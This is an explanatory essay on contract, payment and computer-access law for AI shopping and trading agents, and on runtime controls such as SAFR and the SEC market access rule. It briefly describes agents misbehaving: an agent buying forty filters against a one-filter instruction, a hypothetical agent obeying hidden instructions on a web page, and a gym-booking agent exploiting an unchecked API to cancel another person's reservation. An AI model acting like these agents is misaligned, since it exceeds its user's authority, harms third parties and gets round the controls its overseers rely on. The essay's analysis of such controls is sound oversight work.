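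The computer in the last example followed its owner's programming, whereas the filter agent did not follow its instructions. The drafters called an electronic agent a tool and wrote that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. On that view, the woman is responsible for all forty filters. But they also wrote that UETA is based on the assumption that machines stay within preset programming. They foresaw that AI might one day let computers learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. They didn't indicate whether such a machine's owner should be bound more often or less often, so both sides in a dispute about the filters could cite the same comment.

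State sales law also generally requires a signed writing for goods worth $500 or more, which covers the order for forty filters but would not cover an order for one. UETA lets an electronic record and signature meet that requirement. In the drafters' example of the programmed computer, both the order and the signature count as the buyer's, so the woman could not escape the contract merely because she had signed nothing herself.

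A shop can prove that an order came from the customer by showing that a security procedure, such as a passkey login, worked. She can answer with evidence of forgery or a break-in. A signed mandate like those in the Agent Payments Protocol would be better evidence for both sides. Here it would help the customer because it would show her limit of one filter.

Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, a federal companion to UETA, in June 2000. Its clause on electronic agents, section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The clause doesn't define when an action is attributable, so courts have to rely on other law, which in most states includes section 9 of UETA.

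E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent, which OpenJurist reproduces, is slightly broader than UETA's. It covers software even if a person was involved earlier, as long as no individual reviews or acts "at the time of the action or response". This is almost exactly the boundary between operational and transactional systems. The woman's instruction to buy a filter came before the order, so it doesn't count as review at that time, and neither would a standing limit in a firm's settings. A firm that stops approving toner orders therefore can't argue that the unapproved ones are void for lack of review.

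### Whether the error rule helps

Section 10 of UETA covers mistakes in electronic orders, and its best-known rule protects individuals. If a person makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, she can undo the transaction. She must notify the other party promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have received no benefit from them. The other party can't remove this right through its terms.

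The woman could have used this rule if she had typed 40 in the quantity box herself, on a site with no confirmation page. It doesn't cover her agent's mistake, because the drafters' comments limit the rule to human error and classify an electronic agent's mistake as a system error. Even if a court stretched the rule to cover her, most shops show a summary page before the final click, which gives the buyer's side an opportunity to correct the quantity. Her agent was shown that page and placed the order without correcting it.

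Section 10 has another rule for parties that have agreed on a security procedure to catch errors. Suppose the toner firm and its supplier agree that the supplier's system will send back any order for more than 100 cartridges and wait for a second message. The firm can avoid a mistaken order if it followed the procedure, the supplier didn't, and the procedure would have caught the error. Businesses that trade regularly can make such agreements, but shoppers who buy one filter from a website almost never do.

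That leaves the general law of mistake. In most American states, a party who was the only one mistaken can avoid a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for her, and was not a risk she bore. She also has to show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Ordering forty items instead of one clearly meets the first two conditions. The shop would argue that someone who lets software buy for her with no spending cap bore the risk of what it buys.

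Whether the shop had reason to know depends on the information available to it. An order for forty filters isn't strange, because landlords and plumbers buy in bulk. But if the woman's account showed one filter every six months for three years, delivered to the same apartment, any shop assistant who checked it would have asked whether she meant to order forty. No assistant checked, so a court would have to decide whether a shop has reason to know what is in its own database.

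There is a fair argument that it does. UETA traces the buyer's intention to the way she set up and used her software, and it would be odd to hold the shop to a lower standard. A shop that could have held any order ten times larger than the customer's usual one, and chose not to, decided in advance to let such orders through. But a rule requiring sellers to examine every buyer's history would give them another reason to collect it. The woman's case is plausible only if she can rely on the purchase history.

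### The United Nations model

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models often do.

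Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists facts that help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited from the action. The test matters more than it did in 1999 because another company now usually builds and operates the shopper's agent. In the filter case, the shopper is probably the user under Article 7, since she set the task and would have benefited. An unexpected result does not by itself justify denying attribution.

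UNCITRAL treats what the buyer owes as a separate question from attribution, and offers countries an optional rule for it, Article 8. Under that rule, the seller can't rely on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

The second condition resembles the "reason to know" test in American law, and the purchase history would matter in the same way. How a court would apply the first is harder to predict. Few people who ask for one filter expect forty, but under the guide, a court may consider what the user had been told about how the system works. A provider's warning that its agent sometimes gets quantities wrong could therefore count against the buyer. As such warnings become routine, buyers may find it harder to argue that any mistake was unexpected.

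UETA's rule for individuals and Article 8 cover different mistakes:

| Mistake | UETA's rule for individuals | UNCITRAL's Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The woman types 40 herself | Applies, if the site gave her no chance to correct it | Doesn't apply |
| Her agent orders 40 | Doesn't apply; the law of mistake does | Applies, if both conditions hold |
| The shop's pricing software lists a $36 filter at $3.60 | Doesn't apply; the law of mistake does | Applies, if both conditions hold |

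Countries may leave out Article 8, and UNCITRAL worked on the assumption that existing law can usually deal with unexpected results. Companies can also write their own rule into a contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft.

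### Quoine v. B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

Software has no knowledge in law, so a court deciding what a party knew has to choose a person whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to make that choice in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its trading program off from outside prices, and most offers disappeared from the market. The platform then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had borrowed to trade, buying the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price left. This was B2C2's price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had set it as a fallback for when the software had too little market data to calculate a price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades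 the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the two customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew it. Four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the software until the trades. They asked whether he had known or suspected that anyone who accepted such a price would be acting by mistake, and whether he had set the price to exploit that. He had not, so the contracts stood. The majority also thought that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades.

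The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. At 250 times the market price, such a trader would clearly have thought they were a mistake.

The majority's test suits software like B2C2's, which does only what its author specified. A court can ask the person who chose the number 10 why he chose it. A shop whose checkout runs on ordinary code could also rely on the test. Its programmer knew that some customers buy forty filters on purpose, so the woman would lose.

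The test fits a language model poorly, because nobody writes down its responses in advance. Suppose the shop's sales agent is a language model that accepts her order. The company that trained the model knew nothing about filters or this shop. The shop's employee wrote a short instruction such as "help customers and close sales", and may never have thought about odd quantities. Neither of them chose the response, so asking what they believed when the system was built will nearly always show that neither knew of a mistake, and the seller would win even when the mistake was obvious.

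The model's own records make the problem worse. An agent may write out its reasoning before it acts, and the log might include a line such as "the customer probably wants one filter, but the order is valid". A human salesman who wrote that note would lose the case for his employer. Under the programmer test, the note would be irrelevant unless someone at the shop had read it. Mance's approach works better here because the court asks what a reasonable seller with that information would have understood, and Article 8 allows the same inquiry. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which courts would look for a person's state of mind in a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left it out, so judges will have to decide case by case which factors matter.

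### How far attribution should go

Scholars disagree about whether people should be responsible for everything their agents do. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI systems have no intentions, so the law should judge their conduct by objective standards and hold the people and companies who use them responsible. In their view, replacing a human agent with software should not reduce anyone's duty. Their main examples are defamation and copyright, but the argument extends easily to purchases. If the woman had sent an assistant to the shop with her card and he had come back with forty filters, the shop would have expected her to pay.

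In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White propose that the law treat software more like a human agent. Its acts would then bind the user only within the authority she gave or appeared to give. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) instead classifies programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents.

For the filters, the two approaches probably give the same result. The agent exceeded its actual authority, but the order came from the woman's account, with her card, and the shop had no way to know about the limit. She had created an appearance of authority. The results could differ if the agent opens an account at a shop she has never used, because she has told that shop nothing. The shop's best argument would be that giving the agent her card was enough to create that appearance. If attribution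 depends only on whose tool placed the order, the shop doesn't need that argument.

A limit based on authority is open to abuse because only the user and her provider know what she told the agent. A dishonest buyer could accept the purchases she likes and disown the rest. If the price of filters doubled the week after the order, the woman might claim that she had wanted forty. She can also prevent the mistake more easily than the shop can detect it, for example by giving the agent a card with a $40 limit.

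That reply works less well when a third party causes the mistake. If the agent follows hidden instructions on the seller's or an advertiser's web page and buys forty filters, the woman did nothing careless beyond using the product, and the provider is better placed than she is to defend against such attacks. It would be harsh to make her pay for filters she never wanted. The law of mistake applies when the seller caused the error, but not when an innocent seller's page carried someone else's text.

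Tort law could instead shift the loss to the company that made the agent. The contract would stand, and the woman would pay the shop, then claim the $1,404 for the unwanted filters from that company. The company can fix the fault for every customer at once, so it makes sense to give it a reason to. UNCITRAL leaves such claims untouched. But American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, particularly between parties to a contract, and a provider's terms may limit its liability further. A claim for $1,404 would also rarely justify the cost of a lawyer.

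The law could instead treat the order as a matter of tort rather than contract. The woman would then owe the shop only what it lost by relying on the order, perhaps $30 for packing and delivery, much as Air Canada owed its passenger compensation rather than performance of a promise. This would be fairer to someone whose agent had plainly malfunctioned, but sellers would not know whether an order was a sale until the buyer had looked at it. UETA's drafters wanted to remove that uncertainty.

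For everyday purchases, the better rule seems to be that an AI's order binds the user unless a reasonable seller would have noticed that it was a mistake. This lets sellers rely on ordinary orders. Buyers still bear losses from plausible mistakes they couldn't have prevented, and for those a claim against the AI provider makes more sense than undoing the sale.

### Who bears the payment loss

A contract dispute concerns the woman and the shop. Her bank applies different rules, which depend on how the agent paid.

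Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. If a thief uses a consumer's card, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is gone, and at most $500 if she waits longer. If she ignores a statement for more than 60 days, however, she may have to bear later losses in full. These limits apply only to unauthorized transfers, and a transfer is not unauthorized if she gave the card to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary adds that a consumer is fully liable when someone she authorized exceeds that authority.

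That rule was written with relatives and co-workers in mind, and it isn't clear that software can be the "person" who makes a transfer. The uncertainty helps her little, because either the agent is only her tool and she made the payment herself, or the provider made it using card details she supplied. The rule helps her only with the next order, which she can prevent by telling the bank that the agent's authority has ended.

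Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also limits her loss from unauthorized use to $50. But use is authorized if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. An Alabama appeals court decided a similar case in 1978, *Martin v. American Express*. Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate spent about $5,300. Martin had also asked American Express in writing beforehand not to let the account exceed $1,000. The court held that he had authorized the use by handing over the card, so the $50 limit did not apply. Courts outside Alabama need not follow the decision, but an agent that exceeds a $40 limit is in much the same position as Martin's associate.

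Credit cards still give her more leverage than debit cards. She can dispute a billing error in writing within 60 days of the statement and withhold the disputed sum while the card issuer investigates. A delivery of the wrong quantity counts as a billing error, but the shop will answer that it delivered what her account ordered. In some cases she can also raise her defenses against the shop with the card issuer, up to the amount she hasn't yet paid. That right has geographical limits and depends on the strength of her argument that the shop should have noticed the mistake.

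Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers bank transfers such as wires, mostly between businesses. Suppose a firm's agent makes the same mistake and wires $1,440 to a supplier. If the bank and the firm agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment counts as the firm's even if nobody at the firm authorized it. The exception is if the firm proves that the order came neither from anyone it trusted with payments nor from anyone who got in through a source it controlled. It could hardly prove that about an agent it had installed and given credentials.

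Article 4A has a separate rule for errors. The firm and the bank may have agreed on a check to catch mistakes, such as a phone call for any transfer above $500. If the bank skipped that check, and it would have revealed this mistake, the firm doesn't have to pay the excess. The bank must then try to recover it from the supplier.

| Payment | A thief uses the credentials | The buyer's own agent orders too much |
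|---|---|---|
| Debit card (Regulation E) | The bank, apart from $50 or more depending on how soon she reports it | The consumer |
| Credit card (Regulation Z) | The card issuer, apart from $50 at most | The cardholder, though she may be able to dispute the charge before paying |
| Business wire (Article 4A) | The firm, if the bank followed the agreed procedure and the firm can't prove an outside break-in | The firm, unless the bank skipped an agreed error check |

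All three sets of rules protect people mainly from strangers, and an agent with its owner's credentials isn't a stranger. Even if the bank refunds the payment, the shop could still sue for the price if the contract is valid.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The shops discussed so far were willing to sell to agents, but Amazon was unwilling to deal with one made by the AI company Perplexity. Amazon's lawsuit raised the question of whose permission such an agent needs.

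Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion by Judge Milan Smith, describes how Comet's optional Assistant shops. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have Comet send a label that would have told Amazon when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it.

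Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. To sue under it, a company must have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, although she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon had also spent well over $5,000 on detecting and blocking Comet.

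On this reasoning, a customer can decide who acts for her but not whom Amazon admits to its computers. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported this view. A company had used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the appeals court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter broke the law. No court had applied that rule to an AI agent before. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes that an agent may break the law by continuing to use an account after a website has forbidden it, even if the user has consented.

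Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that the courts suspended the injunction during the appeal, so it never took effect. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, vacated it. The panel held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

The panel reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is a tool. It also reasoned that access means entering a computer system, and that the browser on the user's computer, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The judges noted that the court in the Facebook case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had focused its analysis on authorization.

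Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should be responsible for the Assistant's actions. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. The comparison understates Perplexity's role, since Safari doesn't choose a product and Perplexity's servers tell the Assistant where to click. But the statute is mainly a criminal law, and courts interpret its ambiguities in the defendant's favor, which makes the panel's narrow reading easier to defend.

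The result may depend on where the browser runs. Some assistants run the browser in the provider's data center, so the provider's machines contact the shop directly. Such a provider couldn't make Perplexity's argument in the same form, even if its customers gave identical instructions.

The ruling also leaves open whether a user's permission can override a merchant's ban, because the panel decided the case on the question of access. It concerned only the two computer-access laws, so a shop can still prohibit agents in its terms of service or try to detect and block them without contradicting the ruling. The ruling doesn't help users who regret a purchase either, because if the Assistant is the user's tool when it enters Amazon's store, it is hard to see why it would stop being her tool when it orders forty filters.

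The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. The panel sent the case back to the district court, so the decision is not a final judgment. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit later in August to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless".

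## Automated trading and Singapore's framework for financial agents

Securities firms had to deal with unreviewed orders long before anyone used a language model to buy things. A large broker's software sends orders to exchanges far faster than a person could approve them, and each order that is matched becomes a binding trade. Such software is transactional, even though it contains no language model. American regulators accepted that no person would approve each order and wrote rules about what a broker must have in place instead.

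### The market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), it applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading venue, including those that give their customers such access. A broker must have four things:

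1. Limits set beforehand. The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself. Each limit applies to all orders added together.
2. Automatic checks before an order leaves. The broker needs controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a limit, orders with a wrong-looking price or size, and duplicates.
3. Its own control over the checks, so that a customer in a hurry can't loosen them. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception. A broker may hand over specific regulatory checks by contract, but only to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account.
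4. A yearly review, after which the chief executive certifies that the controls comply with the rule.

For example, a broker might limit a customer's trading program to $5 million. The program has bought shares for $3 million and has another $1.9 million in orders waiting at the exchange. If it sends a new order for $200,000, the broker's software rejects it, because the total would be $5.1 million if every order were filled. A separate check would stop an order for 100,000 shares from a program that usually trades 500, and another would stop the program from sending the same order twenty times in a second.

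This is a standing authorization, like the toner firm's $2,000 limit, except that the software enforcing it is separate from the trading software.

### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the agency's case against the firm, explains what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

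Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and sent each one to the market as one or more "child" orders. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. If Power Peg were switched on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

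In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders, which would open on August 1. Knight's new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth server and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

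On August 1, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. The defective code processed 212 parent orders, and over about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

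Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, but this started Power Peg on those servers as well.

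In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some other traders got a better price than they would have otherwise, and some got a worse one.

### Why watching a screen was too slow

Senior staff saw on their monitoring screen that a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The screen didn't show the limits or any automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

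Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Even if an employee had noticed after 30 seconds and disconnected the router a minute later, Knight would still have had more than $220 million in unwanted positions. The real pace was probably uneven, since more servers became involved partway through, but even at a tenth of the average rate the account would have reached its limit in about eight seconds.

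No one could have approved each trade, since 4 million approvals at one second each would take 46 days without a break. A person could easily have approved the 212 parent orders, but that would not have caught the error, because these were genuine customer orders and the router malfunctioned only after receiving them.

According to the SEC, Knight had checks in the systems that fed its router but lacked adequate controls on the router's output, the last step before orders reached the market. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have shown a few hundred going in and millions coming out. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but it had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders automatically and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

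A limit on the size of each trade would not have helped. The trades averaged only about 100 shares, and the danger came from how many there were. Knight's existing price cap didn't help either, because it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had.

The market access rule was already in force, but it didn't guarantee that a broker had working controls. Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they functioned and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing the drafting error. Even a correctly worded certificate would have relied on the same incomplete review.

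Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million after using leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC (2013) announced that the firm had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. That was less than 3 percent of its trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their routers than the penalty did.

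### Singapore's checkpoint for AI agents

Singapore's framework for AI agents in finance puts a check between an agent's decision and its execution, where Knight's controls were weakest. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), with financial and technology companies on July 3, 2026. Participants included Ant Financial, the Singaporean bank OCBC, Visa and Mastercard, according to a Chinese-language report in The Business Times.

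SAFR is for agents that act on their own, not those that only make recommendations. Fintech News Singapore gives payments, trading orders and credit approvals as examples of what these agents may handle. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the framework's parts. If an agent at a bank wanted to pay the toner firm's $1,860 invoice, the process would go roughly like this:

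1. The agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here the evidence might be the invoice and a delivery note.
2. The system checks the agent's identity against a registry before it evaluates anything else.
3. It retrieves the relevant rules from a "controls repository". These can come from the bank's policies, regulations, the terms of the product and permissions the customer has given.
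4. A "disposition engine" compares the payment with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
5. The system adds the decision to a log that accepts new entries but no edits, and that shows signs of any tampering.

The agent's authority is therefore written in the bank's rulebook and registry, outside the agent. If the rulebook let the agent pay known suppliers up to $2,000, the $1,860 payment would go through automatically and a $5,000 payment could go to a person. "Observe" presumably means recording an action without blocking it, which would be useful for testing a new rule.

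The framework leaves some weaknesses. The envelope contains the agent's account of what it is doing, so if the agent misreads an invoice, its stated reason may repeat the mistake. The system would need to check the amount against the original invoice. A log also helps only if somebody reads it, as Knight's 97 emails show. A bank that checked each action separately could miss a fault like Knight's, in which many individual orders may have looked normal, so its rulebook would also need limits on running totals.

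SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that its publication doesn't mean either will follow. But MAS helped write it and is inviting companies to work on later versions, so if a Singaporean bank without such a checkpoint has an agent that causes a large loss, somebody will probably ask why it didn't have one.

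MAS reports that companies have applied the framework in three areas, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). In payments and treasury work, agents carry out routine transactions within limits. In wealth management they review documents and produce assessments, and in client engagement they draft material for staff. The last two uses are much closer to advisory work, so they do little to test a checkpoint meant to stop harmful actions. None of the three descriptions includes how often the checkpoint stopped bad payments or delayed good ones.

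TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports on a draft proposal from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation. The draft, which is also non-binding, calls for human approval of high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds. That would cover a single very large payment, but not a large number of 100-share trades unless the threshold also applied to their total.

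### What FINRA told American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has published nothing on AI agents as detailed as SAFR. Its 2026 oversight report, released on December 9, 2025, discussed the agents' risks for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's section on generative AI, warns that agents may act without human validation and approval, or beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". The agents' reasoning may be hard to trace afterwards, and they may misuse sensitive data. A general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge a specialized task requires. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the process, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but it sets no thresholds.

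It also creates no new duties. FINRA holds that its rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker that lets an AI agent send orders to an exchange therefore still needs the limits and checks that the 2010 rule requires, as it would for an ordinary order router.

The warning about authority applies more to AI agents than to Knight's router, because programmers can specify exactly which orders a router may send, while an agent must infer what its user intended from a sentence. An agent told to "reduce our exposure to airlines" might sell half the shares or all of them, and both trades could be within the broker's limits.

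In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive, lists trade execution agents among the types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. These agents analyze the market, devise a strategy and carry out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. Most brokers use generative AI for simpler work, and the oversight report found that its most common use was summarizing documents and extracting information from them.

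### Why a contract is harder to check than an order

A stock order has a few fields, chiefly the stock, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price. Software can multiply the quantity by the price and compare the result with a limit. The market's rules settle most other questions, such as when the buyer pays, so the parties don't negotiate them for each trade. A commercial contract also has a price and a quantity, but a sentence anywhere in its terms can add an obligation.

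A supplier might offer the toner firm thirty cartridges at $62 each, on terms that require the firm to buy the same quantity every month for the next three years. The order total is $1,860, which is below the firm's $2,000 limit, so the system accepts. This also commits the firm to buying another 1,080 cartridges for $66,960, which the order total doesn't include.

The firm could respond by rejecting any contract that lasts longer than a month. The next supplier's terms might then require it to cover the supplier's legal costs in a dispute, without limit. The firm can write a rule for each kind of clause that somebody has thought of, but the list is never complete. A second language model could flag unusual terms, but it could also miss a clause in unfamiliar wording.

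The Business Times reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, already uses AI to negotiate general terms and conditions with outside vendors. A spending cap is of little use there, because general terms often don't state a total price.

The harm from a bad clause also takes longer to appear. Knight could see a loss within minutes because shares have a market price. A promise to cover legal costs may cost nothing for two years, and by then the system may have accepted the same clause from 200 suppliers, so an automatic shutdown triggered by losses would come too late. Knight could also sell its unwanted shares to anyone, although at a loss, whereas the toner firm would have to persuade this one supplier to release it.

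Commerce has a large advantage over trading because it is usually slower. Brokers gave up human approval because their orders had to leave within fractions of a second, but an offer that arrives at three in the morning can normally wait until the manager gets to work. A firm that makes twenty contracts a day can have a person read the unusual terms. The need for speed that justifies automatic execution in trading applies in commerce only to purchases that can't wait.

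A firm can also make its contracts more like stock orders. The manager could sign a master agreement with each regular supplier that fixes everything except the product, quantity, price and delivery date, which the system would fill in. Under the agreement, different terms in a later quotation or invoice shouldn't count unless she signs them. Numerical limits would then work almost as well for toner as they do for shares. But the system couldn't buy from a new supplier until a person had read that supplier's terms.

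### Which controls carry over

| Control | In securities trading | In commercial contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total commitments | Blocks orders beyond a credit or capital limit | Works for sums the software can identify, but misses open-ended promises |
| Comparison of orders out with orders in | Would have exposed Knight's fault | Works well if the firm records what it needs |
| Price check | Compares an order with current market prices | Works for standard goods, less well for custom work |
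| Stop switch | Cuts the router off from the market | Prevents new contracts, but leaves existing ones in force |
| Named responsible officer | The chief executive certifies the controls | Works if somebody tests them first |
| Automatic approval of terms | Market rules fix most terms | Works only for wording that a person has already approved |

Caps carry over best when they limit the total over a period as well as each order, like the total budget for recurring payments in the Agent Payments Protocol. The check that Knight lacked, which compares the amount ordered with the amount needed, is just as easy to copy. If the printers need thirty cartridges and the system has already ordered thirty, the mail server or purchasing software should hold the next order until a person reviews it.

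These checks have to be built into the system that sends or receives the order, because an agent can overlook or work around an instruction. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his personal agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent couldn't reverse the cancellation. The article compares this with a brokerage that displays order limits on the screen but doesn't enforce them on the server.

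Companies can separate duties for the same reason. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment. The market access rule applies a similar principle by giving the broker control over the checks on a customer's orders.

A stop switch needs more preparation in commerce. Turning off the toner system's mailbox and card prevents new orders, but a supplier could still accept an offer the system sent an hour earlier. The firm therefore needs a list of open offers and someone authorized to withdraw them, much as a broker must cancel orders still waiting at an exchange. The firm should also decide in advance who may use the switch and when, since Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

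Requiring a named officer to certify a system is the simplest control to copy, but also the one that most easily becomes a formality. Before certifying the toner system, the finance director could have staff use a test account to submit a $5,000 order, a duplicate order and a quotation with an added three-year commitment. The director shouldn't sign if any of them goes through.
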